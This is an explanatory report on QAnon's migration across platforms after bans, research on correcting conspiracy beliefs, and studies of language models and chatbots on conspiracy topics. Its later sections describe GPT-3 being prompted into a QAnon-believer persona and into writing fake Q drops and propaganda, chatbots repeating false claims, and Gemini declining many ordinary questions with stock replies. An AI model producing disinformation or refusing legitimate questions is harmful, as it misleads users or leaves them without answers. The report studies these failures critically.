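The size of that drop is partly due to how the researchers chose their users. They picked people who had posted in QAnon forums before the ban, so they caught many at their most active, and some would have lost interest anyway. The totals also include posts in the banned forums, so a user who posted only there would fall to zero without changing any other habit. The ban very probably reduced QAnon activity on Reddit, since the forums emptied at once and nothing of similar size replaced them. It is less certain how much the ban changed how the users spent their time.

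After Reddit banned its QAnon forums in 2018, many of their users went to Voat, a site with the same layout and a promise of unrestricted speech. Papasavva, Blackburn and colleagues (2020), in *Is it a Qoincidence?*, collected posts from Voat's main QAnon forum and four general ones between May and October 2020. Of the roughly 13,000 accounts with accessible profiles, 17.6 per cent had signed up at the time of the Reddit ban. That is about 2,300 accounts, and it excludes everyone who moved in 2018 and had stopped posting by 2020.

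The QAnon community on Voat was smaller than the one on Reddit, with 20,000 subscribers, but it produced around 100 submissions a day, more than Voat's general news forum with its 100,000 subscribers. Only 346 users wrote those submissions, partly because newcomers could not start a discussion until their comments had earned ten upvotes. Activity peaked on 7 October 2020, which Papasavva and colleagues attribute to Facebook's announcement of its own QAnon ban.

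Voat closed on 25 December 2020 because its owner could not keep it going, and part of the community moved again, to a similar site called Poal. *Waiting for Q* (2023) tracked both moves and found that the number of QAnon users fell with each ban. It also found that QAnon followers on Poal, many of them from Voat, began planning the attack on the Capitol shortly after Voat closed. The attack took place less than two weeks after the closure. A smaller audience is therefore not necessarily less dangerous, though these users may have been just as committed when they were on Reddit.

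### Telegram after the bans of 2020

The larger companies acted two years after Reddit. During 2020 Twitter restricted some 150,000 accounts and suspended more than 7,000. Facebook banned QAnon across its services in October, and YouTube followed soon after. Followers moved to services with looser rules, including Gab, Parler and above all Telegram, a messaging app whose public channels can have any number of subscribers.

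Hoseini, Melo and colleagues (2021) collected 4.5 million messages, dated up to March 2021, from 161 QAnon groups and channels for *On the Globalization of the QAnon Conspiracy Theory Through Telegram*. The numbers of messages and senders rose sharply after October 2020, which the researchers attributed to Facebook's ban on QAnon. Activity peaked in early 2021, around the time of the Capitol attack.

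By then the movement on Telegram was mostly German-speaking. English had been the main language in late 2019, and Portuguese overtook it for a few months as the pandemic reached Brazil. German was consistently ahead from June 2020. Across the dataset, 58 per cent of the groups and channels used mainly German and 24 per cent mainly English. Americans still supplied material, however, and 69 per cent of the messages forwarded from English-language groups to other groups in the dataset went to German-speaking ones.

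This growth cannot all be migration from American platforms. German was ahead before Facebook's October ban, and a German or Brazilian user may have met QAnon on Telegram first. Believers also had local reasons to take it up. *New world order, globalism and QAnon communities on Brazilian Telegram* (Silva, 2024) describes QAnon there as a hub that connects theories about globalism and a "New World Order", which attract people from anti-vaccine groups.

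Telegram shows how many views each channel message has, which is a closer measure of reach than any of the data in the Reddit studies. The median QAnon message had 1,986 views, compared with 236 in a set of groups that discussed the news and politics of 2020. By early 2021, the average QAnon message received over 10,000 views, up from about 1,000 in September 2019.

The comparison probably overstates QAnon's relative audience. Hoseini and colleagues found 77 of their QAnon groups and channels through links on Twitter and Facebook, then added 84 more from the sources that those groups forwarded most. They did not extend the comparison set in the same way. Channels that people forward often are likely to have large audiences, and up to two fifths of the QAnon messages with view counts came from the added channels. The rise in views over time is harder to attribute to this sampling difference,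 but view counts don't measure how many people were reached, because someone who reads ten channels is counted in all ten.

### Twitter after 6 January 2021

On 8 January 2021, two days after the attack on the Capitol, Twitter suspended Trump and began removing about 70,000 other accounts, many of which had promoted QAnon. In the best-known study of the result, published in *Nature* in 2024, McCabe and colleagues found that misinformation on Twitter fell by more than the removed accounts had been posting themselves. According to Tech Policy Press, followers of those accounts had less to reshare, and other users who regularly spread false claims, including QAnon followers, chose to leave Twitter. In the study's panel of users, the number sharing QAnon content dropped from about 650 to about 200 within two weeks.

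In *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 400 million tweets about vaccines from 2020 to 2022 and reached a more negative conclusion about the same removals. The accounts Twitter had targeted became less active after 8 January, but their tweets received more retweets per follower and linked to worse sources. The same happened among accounts with similar politics. By the end of 2022 communities sceptical of vaccines were producing about 60 per cent of the tweets in the sample, up from roughly 25 per cent before Twitter began removing vaccine misinformation.

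These results conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a group of accounts posts 100 tweets a day with 20 retweets each, and after the removals posts 40 with 30 retweets each. If its number of followers stays the same, virality rises by half, but total retweets fall from 2,000 to 1,200. McCabe and colleagues looked at the total amount of misinformation over a fairly short period, while Broniatowski and colleagues looked at one subject over almost three years. During those years vaccines became a political cause, which may have helped sceptical accounts more than anything Twitter did.

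Broniatowski and colleagues instead propose that Twitter's design makes removals easy to get round. Anyone could retweet anyone, so when one account disappeared, its audience could find the same claim through a neighbouring one. This explanation fits the pattern they found, but they tested it mainly by simulation and avoid calling their results causal.

Twitter later reversed many of its suspensions. Elon Musk bought the company, which he later renamed X, in October 2022. In November he restored Trump's account and announced an amnesty for other suspended users, and Twitter stopped enforcing its rules on medical misinformation. Any increase in conspiracy content after that could come from the returning accounts, the weaker rules or users who saw the change of owner as an invitation to post it.

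### Why a ban's effect is hard to isolate

The effect of a ban is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, and nobody can observe the latter. A before-and-after comparison assumes that nothing else would have changed, which is a poor assumption for January 2021. Q had fallen silent a month before Twitter acted. The Capitol attack had just embarrassed some followers and made others fear arrest. Twelve days after the suspensions, Biden took office without the arrests QAnon had promised.

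One way to separate a ban's effect from that of outside events is to subtract the change on a similar service without a ban. Suppose QAnon posts fall from 1,000 to 400 a day on the service with the ban and from 1,000 to 700 on the other. Outside events would then seem to account for 300 of the 600 lost posts, and the ban for the other 300.

The more people a ban drives to the comparison service, the more this calculation overstates the ban's effect. If 100 of the 700 posts on that service come from people who moved there because of the ban, the count there would have fallen to 600 without them. Outside events would then account for 400 lost posts and the ban for only 200.

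For *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, Buntain and Snegovaya (2025) surveyed Twitter users around the 2020 election and followed 1,778 of their accounts for two years. They compared these with Reddit accounts that had behaved similarly before January 2021. They estimated each service's earlier trend and looked for a sudden jump or change of direction on 8 January, rather than subtracting one service's results from the other's.

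The Twitter users began sharing news from more extreme sites immediately after the removals, a shift about as large as going from The Washington Post to HuffPost. Over the following year they drifted back towards the centre. The Reddit accounts did neither, so the news alone is less likely to explain the pattern.

A quarter of the Twitter accounts were no longer active by April 2022, and conservatives' accounts were more likely to be inactive, so the later drift may partly reflect which accounts remained. The study also measured only the political slant of the news sites people shared, which doesn't distinguish a QAnon believer who links to Fox News from any other conservative who does.

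Counting QAnon content directly has its own problem, because followers can change their vocabulary. They used to be easy to recognise by the Q hashtags in their profiles. In an interview with Coda Story, Holt discussed how their language had changed. If believers drop the slogans to avoid suspension, searches for them will show a decline in QAnon even if nobody has left or changed their mind.

The studies give good reason to think that large, sudden removals reduce QAnon activity on the service that carries them out. The evidence for the internet as a whole is weaker, since most of the studies follow only one or two services. All the major bans were in place by March 2021, and every later PRRI survey found a larger share of QAnon believers than the survey that month. Belief might have risen faster without the bans, so this does not show that they failed.

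### A prediction reposted after its date

On 21 June 2026 an account called MrPool claimed on Telegram and X that investigators had found a secret server at Barack Obama's home in Washington. The post gave a time for the discovery, a number of classified memos and a supposed sealed indictment. It also said there were "13 days until July 4th", when a "shadow president" would be revealed. Trump was still president when he gave a speech that day.

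On 29 November another X account, named after John F. Kennedy Jr., whom some QAnon followers believe to be alive, posted the same text. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) compared the versions and found them identical, down to the triangle symbols at the beginning and end. The new post still included the countdown to 4 July, which had passed 21 weeks earlier.

Both accounts had a Q in their names and were posting openly on X, which had removed thousands of similar accounts when it was called Twitter. Q's followers have long excused failed predictions, but in this case someone reposted one without changing the date, which suggests that the theory needs little new writing to keep circulating.

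## Experiments on correcting conspiracy beliefs without AI

QAnon has kept followers through years of failed predictions. Psychologists disagree about why such beliefs are so hard to correct, and each explanation implies that a different kind of correction should work.

### Why believers might resist correction

Conspiracy theories may meet psychological needs, such as the wish to feel safe, in control or special. If someone believes in QAnon's Storm because it makes a frightening world seem orderly, pointing out that the predicted arrests never happened should have little effect. Helping that person feel more secure should weaken the belief, even if nobody mentions QAnon.

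Experiments give this idea mixed support. *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories* (O'Mahony, Brassil and colleagues, 2023) reviewed several attempts to make people feel more in control. Some lowered conspiracy belief and others slightly raised it. In another study, making people feel ostracised raised belief, and asking them to think about their own values counteracted the effect. A meta-analysis of such motives by Biddlestone (2025) found that their links with conspiracy belief were weaker in experiments than in correlational studies, though still present.

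Belief in a conspiracy theory can also express membership of a group. A QAnon follower whose friends are all followers may lose them by doubting Q, and so has a reason to dismiss evidence without weighing it. In that case, corrections should work best when they come from the believer's own side and worst when the theory has become part of party politics.

A third possibility is that conspiracy theories are self-sealing, meaning that believers can read evidence against the plot as part of the plot. Under Bayes' rule, the odds of a claim after new evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the evidence's probability if the claim is true to its probability if the claim is false. If a believer thinks officials would deny the cabal's existence whether or not it was real, the ratio is 1 and a denial changes nothing. If the believer thinks guilty officials are twice as likely to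 issue a denial as innocent ones, a denial doubles the odds that the cabal exists. The believer's arithmetic is correct, but the assumption about officials is wrong. Corrections should therefore fail when they rely on someone the believer already suspects, and do better when the believer can check the evidence personally.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand suggest in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* that earlier corrections were too generic. Committed believers often know a great deal about their theory, and two people can believe the same theory for different reasons. A general statement that no child trafficking ring exists doesn't answer someone who was convinced by a particular leaked email. If this is right, a detailed reply to a person's own reasons should work even on committed believers. The researchers went on to test this with an AI.

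### When John F. Kennedy Jr. did not return

President Kennedy's son John died in a plane crash in 1999. In 2018 some QAnon followers decided that he had survived and that he was Q. On 25 July that year, Q flatly denied that Kennedy was alive. According to Religion Dispatches' *QAnon's Predictions Haven't Come True*, an influential QAnon documentary still claimed that Kennedy was alive and that Q was spreading disinformation to protect him.

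Followers expected Kennedy to appear at a Trump rally on 17 October 2020. When he didn't, people in QAnon chats on Telegram took it as further evidence of the deep state, calling the prediction a plot to discredit them. Some suspected that its promoters were plants, and members urged one another to go back to the original drops.

Something similar happened the next spring, when followers expected Trump to be inaugurated on 4 March 2021. Byline Times (2021) reported that influencers began calling the date a "false flag" a few weeks in advance. The day after, one follower quoted in Vice's *Trump Isn't Magically President Again, But QAnon Is OK With That* said that Q had never mentioned 4 March.

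On the day of Biden's inauguration, some followers took the 17 flags behind Trump as a signal, because Q is the 17th letter of the alphabet, but another wrote "It is sadly, sadly over", according to the Press Herald. In *How QAnon Reacts to Failed Predictions*, McDonald (2021) found that the main channels and influencers were as active in late March as they had been before January. He also found that some members had left, although many of the influencers who stepped away soon came back. Channel activity is a poor measure of how many people stopped believing, because most of those who quit stop posting.

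Accounts of QAnon often cite *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by Leon Festinger and two colleagues about a group that expected a flood and a rescue by flying saucers in December 1954. In the book, members became more committed when nothing happened and began to seek converts. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, used newly unsealed archives to show that this account is false. The group had sought converts before the date, and afterwards its leader recanted and the group dissolved. Kelly argues that failed prophecies often destroy movements, and that scholars have missed this because surviving groups are easier to study. QAnon's survival may therefore be an exception.

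### What worked in experiments up to 2020

O'Mahony and colleagues found 25 studies of attempts to change conspiracy beliefs, published between 2013 and 2020, with a total of 7,179 participants. The studies included 48 comparisons, a few of which tested ways to increase belief. Belief changed in 21 of the 48, usually by a small amount.

They measured the size of each change with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores vary). On a 0 to 100 belief scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, a *d* of 0.2 would mean a difference of 5 points and a *d* of 1.3 a difference of about 33. In the table, a positive number means that belief fell.

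| Method | Effect (*d*) | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Prebunking with facts | 1.31 | Belief in a particular theory |
| Prebunking with logic | 0.91 | Belief in a particular theory |
| Prebunking about vaccines | −0.10 to 0.62 | Belief in a particular theory |
| Encouraging resistance to persuasion | 0.30 to 0.56 | General conspiracy thinking |
| Encouraging analytical thinking | 0.34 to 0.49 | Mostly general conspiracy thinking |
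| Debunking with facts, motives and fallacies | 0.37 | General conspiracy thinking |
| Debunking with facts alone | 0.13 to 0.29 | General conspiracy thinking |
| Ridicule | 0.11 to 0.20 | General conspiracy thinking |
| Appeals to empathy | 0.05 to 0.10 | General conspiracy thinking |

Debunking means arguing against a false claim after someone has encountered it. Orosz and colleagues compared three ways of debunking conspiracy theories in a 2016 Hungarian experiment. One group received arguments about the theories' factual errors, another received ridicule of the people who believe them, and a third received an appeal to empathy that described the harm such beliefs do. Compared with a control group, the factual arguments lowered belief by 0.27 and ridicule lowered it by 0.20, though the ridicule result narrowly missed statistical significance. The appeal to empathy had no clear effect.

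Prebunking, also called inoculation, means warning people about a false claim or a misleading technique before they encounter it. People typically read a weakened version of the conspiracy argument together with a rebuttal. O'Mahony and colleagues compare this to a vaccine and conclude that it works much better than debunking afterwards, probably because it is easier to stop a belief from forming than to remove one that a person may have defended for years.

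But the table exaggerates prebunking's advantage. All the prebunking experiments measured belief in the particular theory they warned about, while the experiments on plain counter-argument measured conspiracy thinking in general, which is harder to change, as O'Mahony and colleagues themselves point out. A rebuttal might refute one theory without making someone less suspicious of governments in general.

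Jolley and Douglas made a fairer comparison by giving people the same kinds of argument about vaccines in different orders. In their first experiment, conspiracy arguments alone raised belief by 0.66 compared with a control group. Belief ended 0.10 above the control group when people read the rebuttal first and 0.39 above it when they read it second. In the second experiment, belief fell by 0.62 with the rebuttal first and by 0.31 with it second. Prebunking therefore did about 0.3 better than a later rebuttal in both experiments, although two of the four results with a rebuttal were not statistically significant. This advantage is worthwhile but far smaller than the gap between 1.31 and 0.27.

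The two largest prebunking effects come from one article by Banas and Miller. They also found that warning people that someone was about to try to inoculate them removed much of the benefit. QAnon followers who have heard for years that fact-checkers work for the cabal have had a similar warning.

The evidence on analytical thinking is also narrow. It comes from four experiments in a single article. Some of these experiments had people read text in a hard-to-read font, on the theory that the effort would make them think more carefully. Later researchers failed to reproduce a result that the article had relied on as evidence of this effect. Half of all the studies in the review came from three research groups.

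### Why fact-checking looks better in newer work

A much larger meta-analysis, Stasielowicz's *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, found more favourable results for fact-checking. It combined 273 results from 56 samples, with 27,996 participants. The average effect was 0.16 standard deviations, or 4 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 25. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who had received a correction would have a lower belief score than a randomly chosen person who had not about 55 per cent of the time.

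Some methods did better than that. According to Dolan (2026), in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, checking a theory's dates, numbers, quotations and contradictions helped, while ridicule and general lessons in scepticism did less well. Effects were also larger when the arguments addressed the beliefs that the questionnaire asked about. This probably explains much of the disagreement with the 2023 review, whose debunking experiments used general questionnaires. It also fits the idea that earlier corrections were too generic, though a message written for one theory is still much less specific than an answer to one believer's reasons.

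Correcting a specific claim may change only people's belief in that claim. Carey and colleagues (2024) showed people a fact-check of claims that fraud had decided the 2022 election for governor of Arizona. The fact-check reduced belief in the fraud and in the claim that the wrong candidate had won, but it had no measurable effect on confidence in the 2022 or 2020 elections as a whole, or on how much fraud people thought there was nationwide. A QAnon follower could likewise accept that the pizzeria in the Pizzagate story has no basement and still believe in the cabal.

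Prebunking failed in one notable study, *Fighting fire with fire* (Biddlestone, Green and colleagues, 2025), which tried to turn suspicion against conspiracy theories by telling people that someone was secretly spreading those theories to manipulate them. The first of its two experiments divided 720 people among five groups. One read conspiracy theories about COVID-19 vaccines. Another read about an EU investigation which had concluded that the Russian, Chinese and Iranian governments were covertly spreading such theories. Two more read both texts, in opposite orders, and the fifth was a control group.

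The second experiment, with 1,077 people, was about the claim that climate change is a hoax. It compared the new message with a standard prebunking message, the conspiracy theory alone, and a neutral text about how scientists measure temperature. Neither kind of prebunking reduced belief in the theories in either experiment, although in the climate experiment both kinds made people more likely to believe that others were deliberately spreading the hoax claim. Biddlestone and colleagues published their hypotheses and methods in advance, which was not the case for most of the studies in the 2023 review, so this result deserves considerable weight.

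Stasielowicz judged 82 per cent of the studies in his meta-analysis to be at high risk of bias. Some bias is hard to avoid, because anyone who has just read a rebuttal of a conspiracy theory can guess what the researchers hope to see, and some participants may report less belief out of politeness. However, studies at higher risk of bias did not report larger effects, which is mildly reassuring.

### Continued influence and backfire

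A false claim may keep influencing people even after they accept a correction. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), Johnson and Seifert had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message said a closet contained paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said it had been empty. Many readers who remembered the correction still used the paint and gas to explain the fire. They did so less often if the messages offered another cause, such as arson.

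People often keep relying on misinformation after it has been corrected, which is known as the continued influence effect. One explanation is that a bare correction leaves the event unexplained, so people fall back on the only cause they have. Conspiracy theories are well suited to fill that gap because they offer a culprit for events that may have no satisfying explanation. Stasielowicz found some evidence that corrections work better when they include an alternative explanation, but Biddlestone and colleagues note that the benefit has not been consistent.

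A more alarming possibility is that a correction backfires, making people believe the claim more strongly than before. Suppose people who have never heard a claim rate it at 20 on a 0 to 100 scale, and people who have heard it rate it at 60. If a correction lowers the second group's rating to 35, the claim has a continued influence of 15 points. The correction has backfired if it instead raises their rating to 65.

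The fear that corrections backfire comes largely from *When Corrections Fail* (2010), in which Nyhan and Reifler found that conservatives became more likely to believe that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction after reading a correction. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Wood and Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and found no backfire on any of them. *Political Misinformation and Factual Corrections on the Facebook News Feed* tested corrections on a realistic copy of Facebook and found that they improved the accuracy of people's beliefs by 0.62 points on a five-point scale.

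Backfire is probably rare because it requires someone to treat a correction as evidence for the claim it disputes, which is an unusual reaction. Someone who distrusts a fact-checker can ignore the correction and believe the claim as much as before. Small experiments can also produce apparent backfire by chance, especially when researchers divide the participants into many subgroups.

The evidence for the three cases of "backfiring" in the 2023 review is weak. Conspiracy belief rose by about 0.1 in each case, and two of the increases were not statistically significant. The third came from Jolley and Douglas's first experiment, in which people read a rebuttal and then conspiracy arguments. Their belief ended slightly above the control group's but well below that of people who had read only the conspiracy arguments, so the rebuttal had protected them.

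Phillips and colleagues looked for a different kind of backfire in *Conspiracy or Public Service* (2026). In the days before the 2024 US election, they randomly assigned 2,409 American Facebook users to see either a generic Facebook fact-check or the site's login screen, then measured their conspiracy beliefs. The fact-check had no overall effect, but it increased belief in conspiracy theories about Facebook itself among strong conservatives who were already inclined to see conspiracies. Conspiracy beliefs also rose among some political independents and fell among others.

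These conservatives became more suspicious of the company that showed them the fact-check, as one would expect if believers treat corrections as part of the conspiracy. Group identity could also explain this, since many conservatives regard fact-checkers as opponents, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Findings about small subgroups also need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

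Soon after the election, Mark Zuckerberg ended Facebook's fact-checking programme, arguing that fact-checkers "have destroyed more trust than they have created". The experiment provides little evidence for his claim among users as a whole, but it tested only one fact-check, and years of fact-checking might have a different effect.

### Committed believers, lasting effects and behaviour

Few of these experiments were designed to study people like the QAnon followers who waited for Kennedy. Many used students or ordinary online volunteers, and someone who agrees with a conspiracy theory in a survey may rarely think about it. Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks*, did select believers, but only those who had rated a theory between 6 and 9 out of 10, which excluded people who were completely certain.

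Some of these participants wrote about their reasons for believing the theory and others about their reservations. Neither group received new facts. On average, belief fell after both tasks, about as much as it did after a conversation with a chatbot that asked similar questions. Belief in ordinary claims, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism, fell by a similar amount, so part of the change may be a general loss of confidence that has little to do with conspiracy theories. Part may also be statistical, because people selected for high ratings tend to give somewhat lower ones the second time.

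The participants most prone to conspiracy thinking did not change their ratings. Stasielowicz, however, found slightly larger effects in samples that began with moderate or high belief. The two results are compatible because belief cannot fall far in a sample where it is already low, and a sample with a fairly high average may still contain few people who are deeply committed to a theory.

It is also unclear how long the effects last. Most experiments measured belief within minutes of the correction. The only one in the 2023 review with a longer interval tested a three-month university course on telling science from pseudoscience, which reduced conspiracy belief by 1.07. Few people will take such a course to change their beliefs about QAnon. The American Psychological Association's *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* reports that the effects of prebunking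 against misinformation in general lasted at least a week, and three months or more when people received short reminders. Those studies measured how reliable people found false content, which is easier to change than an established belief.

Researchers have seldom checked what people do after these experiments. Every comparison in the 2023 review relied on what participants said they believed. Biddlestone and colleagues also asked about plans to get vaccinated or cut carbon emissions, but people do not always carry out their plans.

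It may be possible to change people's behaviour without first changing their conspiracy beliefs. Biddlestone and colleagues describe a study by Winter and colleagues in which people with a strong tendency to believe conspiracy theories were more likely to oppose wind farms. A short message about the benefits of wind energy made them more willing to support one, without having to talk them out of any conspiracy theory.

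## Tests of what language models write about conspiracy theories

People took time to write nearly all the corrections in those experiments, whereas a language model can write an argument for or against a conspiracy theory in seconds. Researchers first tested whether a model could imitate conspiracy theorists on request, and later examined how public chatbots answer questions about conspiracy theories. The early tests used GPT-3, which far more capable models have since replaced, so their results are best read as a minimum for what models can write today.

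### GPT-3 as a QAnon believer

Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse, who studied extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, asked GPT-3 about QAnon for *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*. Without examples to follow, GPT-3 gave neutral and largely accurate answers. It dated Q's first post to 28 October 2017 and wrote that there was no evidence that Q was a military intelligence official.

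The researchers then gave the same model the same list of questions, this time preceded by three example questions with answers from a believer's point of view. GPT-3 now answered that Q was a high-level insider exposing the deep state. It also answered as a believer on subjects that the examples had not covered, such as vaccines.

McGuffie and Newhouse describe the neutral answers as correct, but at least one was wrong. GPT-3 wrote that, according to Q's posts, John F. Kennedy Jr. had faked his death and was in hiding, but Q had denied this. Given the slanted examples, GPT-3 wrote that the deep state had murdered Kennedy, which also wasn't what Q had written.

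McGuffie and Newhouse worried more about how easily GPT-3 switched ideologies than about the quality of its prose. In 2019 their centre had to train GPT-2, the previous model, for 10 to 12 hours to get extremist manifestos, and everything it wrote afterwards sounded like a manifesto. GPT-3 needed only a few examples and could change ideology when the examples changed. To avoid picking flattering results, the researchers published only text from their first or second attempt. However, they relied on their own judgement that such text would pass as genuine on an extremist forum.

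### Six jobs from a disinformation campaign

Eight months later, CSET published *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, for which its researchers had GPT-3 attempt six jobs that are common in disinformation campaigns.

| Job | What GPT-3 had to write | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reiteration | Many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial | Excellent, with little human help |
| Elaboration | A medium-length story with a given worldview, from a prompt such as a headline | Good, but consistent only after extra training |
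| Manipulation | A news article rewritten with a new slant | Reasonably good, in a small test |
| Seeding | New material for a conspiracy theory such as QAnon | Easy imitation of Q's style |
| Wedging | Messages to members of a religious or racial group, meant to divide people or prompt them to act | Credible within minutes, with human help |
| Persuasion | Messages meant to change people's views on a political issue | Some survey respondents changed their position |

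The researchers classed the fake Q drops as "seeding". They showed a related demonstration at a security conference in 2021, using a mock social network on which GPT-3 wrote every post. They gave GPT-3 five tweets about QAnon and election fraud, the names of a few states and some hashtags. Infosecurity Magazine (2021) reports that the output mentioned Huma Abedin, an aide to Hillary Clinton whose name did not appear in the inputs. GPT-3 had evidently learned who QAnon's villains were from its training text.

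The test is a weaker guide to seeding than its name suggests, because GPT-3 was adding to a theory that people had already spent three years writing about. Inventing a theory that strangers will take up is a different task, and few people who try it succeed.

GPT-3 was weaker at longer texts. CSET republished an interview about the study in which the interviewer noted that GPT-3's logic tended to break down after a few paragraphs. When the team gave it headlines and had it write articles in the style of particular newspapers, its accuracy at matching the style of The New York Times was only 52 per cent, according to a classifier that CSET had built. Extreme headlines gave more consistent results than neutral ones. QAnon suited GPT-3 because the theory is extreme and Q drops do not follow a line of argument.

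The team also had GPT-3 rewrite five Associated Press reports. One described how Trump did not ask his supporters to disperse after they stormed the Capitol. In GPT-3's version, Trump was saddened by the events and wanted his supporters to be peaceful. The rewritten articles scored lower for authenticity than the originals, but a disinformation campaign could discard the worst of them.

The best results came from people working with the model and discarding its weaker output. According to Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021), CSET concluded that no system of the time could fully replace the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that ran fake accounts during the 2016 American election. The Next Web (2021) made the same point more bluntly in reply to the press coverage, saying that GPT-3 could not dupe people on its own. CSET expected managers to instruct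 a machine and pick its best messages, which would still save most of the writing.

### Whether GPT-3's messages changed minds

The team could not test the Q drops on believers, but they did test persuasion on ordinary political questions. They had GPT-3 write short messages for and against withdrawing American troops from Afghanistan and imposing sanctions on China, then chose which ones to show survey respondents. After respondents read five messages against sanctions, the share who opposed them doubled. IFLScience reports that the sample was 1,171 Americans, who found the messages at least somewhat convincing 63 per cent of the time.

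A doubling is a poor measure of how many people changed their minds, because it can be a rise from 10 to 20 per cent or from 40 to 80. Most Americans also have little personal stake in sanctions on China, and a committed QAnon follower is unlikely to be persuaded as easily.

Later studies compared GPT-3 with human writers. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) found that its propaganda persuaded readers nearly as well as real propaganda from Iran or Russia. In *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans* (2023), 697 people read real tweets and tweets by GPT-3 on subjects that included the flat Earth and a supposed link between 5G and COVID-19, and judged whether each tweet was true and whether a person had written it. GPT-3 was better than the human writers at both informing and misleading them.

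Researchers paid or recruited the readers in these comparisons, but a disinformation campaign has to find its own. In *Disinformation at Scale*, Lohn and Musser (2021) estimated what that would involve for a campaign that wrote 1 per cent of the messages on a network carrying 850 million a day. GPT-3 took about 1.5 seconds to write a short message, so writing 8.5 million a day would have kept roughly 150 copies of it running around the clock. At $50 an hour for each copy's processors, this would have cost about $65 million a year. If each account posted once an hour, the campaign would also have needed 350,000 accounts.

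The cost of generating the text has fallen steeply since then, but cheaper models do not reduce the number of accounts needed to post it. For comparison, Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts after the attack on the Capitol. Because a campaign would need so many accounts, CSET recommended that companies look for fake ones instead of trying to detect machine-written messages. Even 350,000 accounts would reach hardly anyone if nobody followed them, and a test of GPT-3's writing cannot measure reach.

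### What chatbots tell a curious user

The researchers who tested GPT-3 tried to make it write propaganda at a time when few people could use the model. Most people now use language models through public chatbots with guardrails, which are training and rules that lead a model to refuse or redirect harmful requests. Auditors test these chatbots by asking them a fixed list of questions and scoring the answers.

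FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025), in *Just Asking Questions*, played a "casually curious" user who had heard about a conspiracy theory and wanted to know more. In November 2024 they questioned two versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Google's Gemini, Perplexity, and Grok in both its normal mode and a jokey "Fun Mode". They asked about five old theories:

- that the government spreads harmful substances through aircraft trails
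- that someone other than Lee Harvey Oswald was behind the Kennedy assassination
- that the American government staged or allowed the 9/11 attacks
- that Barack Obama was born in Kenya
- that a global plot is replacing white populations

They added four conspiracy theories that were then in the news, including claims that Democrats had created Hurricane Milton and that Trump had staged the attempt on his life. The list did not include QAnon.

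Coders checked each chatbot answer for ten features, such as whether it countered the theory with facts or presented it as equal to the accepted account. One reliability check used 63 answers, about a tenth of the data, which implies a total of roughly 630. Most chatbots described the theory, called it a conspiracy theory and gave facts against it. Perplexity did so most consistently and also pointed users to good sources.

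Gemini often avoided the subject. It answered 36 questions, mostly political ones, with one of three stock replies, and one of those replies suggested a Google search. The 36 were about two fifths of the questions it was asked, if every chatbot received the same list. Grok performed worst, especially in Fun Mode, which usually gave noncommittal answers. When asked where to learn more about 9/11 as an inside job, Fun Mode listed websites that promote the theory, along with some criticism of them. X removed the button for Fun Mode the following month.

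The wording of the questions made little difference. The chatbots countered with facts 78 per cent of the time when a question took the theory for granted, for example by asking why the CIA killed Kennedy, and 73 per cent of the time when it was neutral. Since the researchers asked no follow-up questions, they could not tell whether a persistent user would have drawn more support for a theory from the chatbots. They also did not instruct the chatbots to argue for a theory, whereas *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) did.

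Every chatbot treated the Kennedy assassination differently from the other theories. They listed several possible culprits alongside the official findings and encouraged users to look into them. FitzGerald and colleagues accept that real questions about the case remain open but still consider these answers a failure, because people who believe one conspiracy theory tend to believe others. That seems harsh, since an answer that admits some doubt about the assassination may be accurate, while one that admits doubt about Obama's birthplace would not be.

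The chatbots' responses were most disapproving of racist claims, particularly antisemitic ones. Even Fun Mode did not treat both sides as equal when asked about the claim that Israel was to blame for 9/11. The researchers conclude that companies build guardrails topic by topic and prioritize subjects that could embarrass them. Gemini's identical replies are good evidence of a deliberate rule. The evidence is weaker for the other chatbots, which may have learned from a lot of text that condemns antisemitic claims more strongly than theories about Kennedy.

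FitzGerald and colleagues also worry that a firm rebuttal could drive a curious user towards conspiracy sites, but the experiments on correction give little support for this. Gemini may create a greater risk by not answering, because that leaves the user to look elsewhere for an answer.

### How NewsGuard's failure rates can rise and fall at once

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has audited chatbots repeatedly since 2024. The audits usually cover false claims in the news, many of which come from foreign propaganda and not all of which are conspiracy theories. In one early test, NewsGuard gave ten chatbots nearly 600 prompts about 19 false stories from a Russian network, and the chatbots repeated the stories in a third of their answers, according to The Independent's *Top AI chatbots are beginning to spew Russian propaganda, report warns*.

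The most widely reported result came from NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). Ten chatbots repeated false claims 18 per cent of the time in August 2024 and 35 per cent a year later. NewsGuard blamed the increase on web search, because chatbots that had once declined to discuss recent events now looked them up and sometimes relied on propaganda sites.

A month earlier, NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) had reported a very different result. Eleven chatbots repeated false claims 20 per cent of the time, barely higher than the rate in August 2024. The table also shows the percentage of answers that debunked the claim, which for the two August audits is calculated by subtracting the other two columns from 100.

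| Audit | Repeated the claim | Declined to answer | Debunked the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

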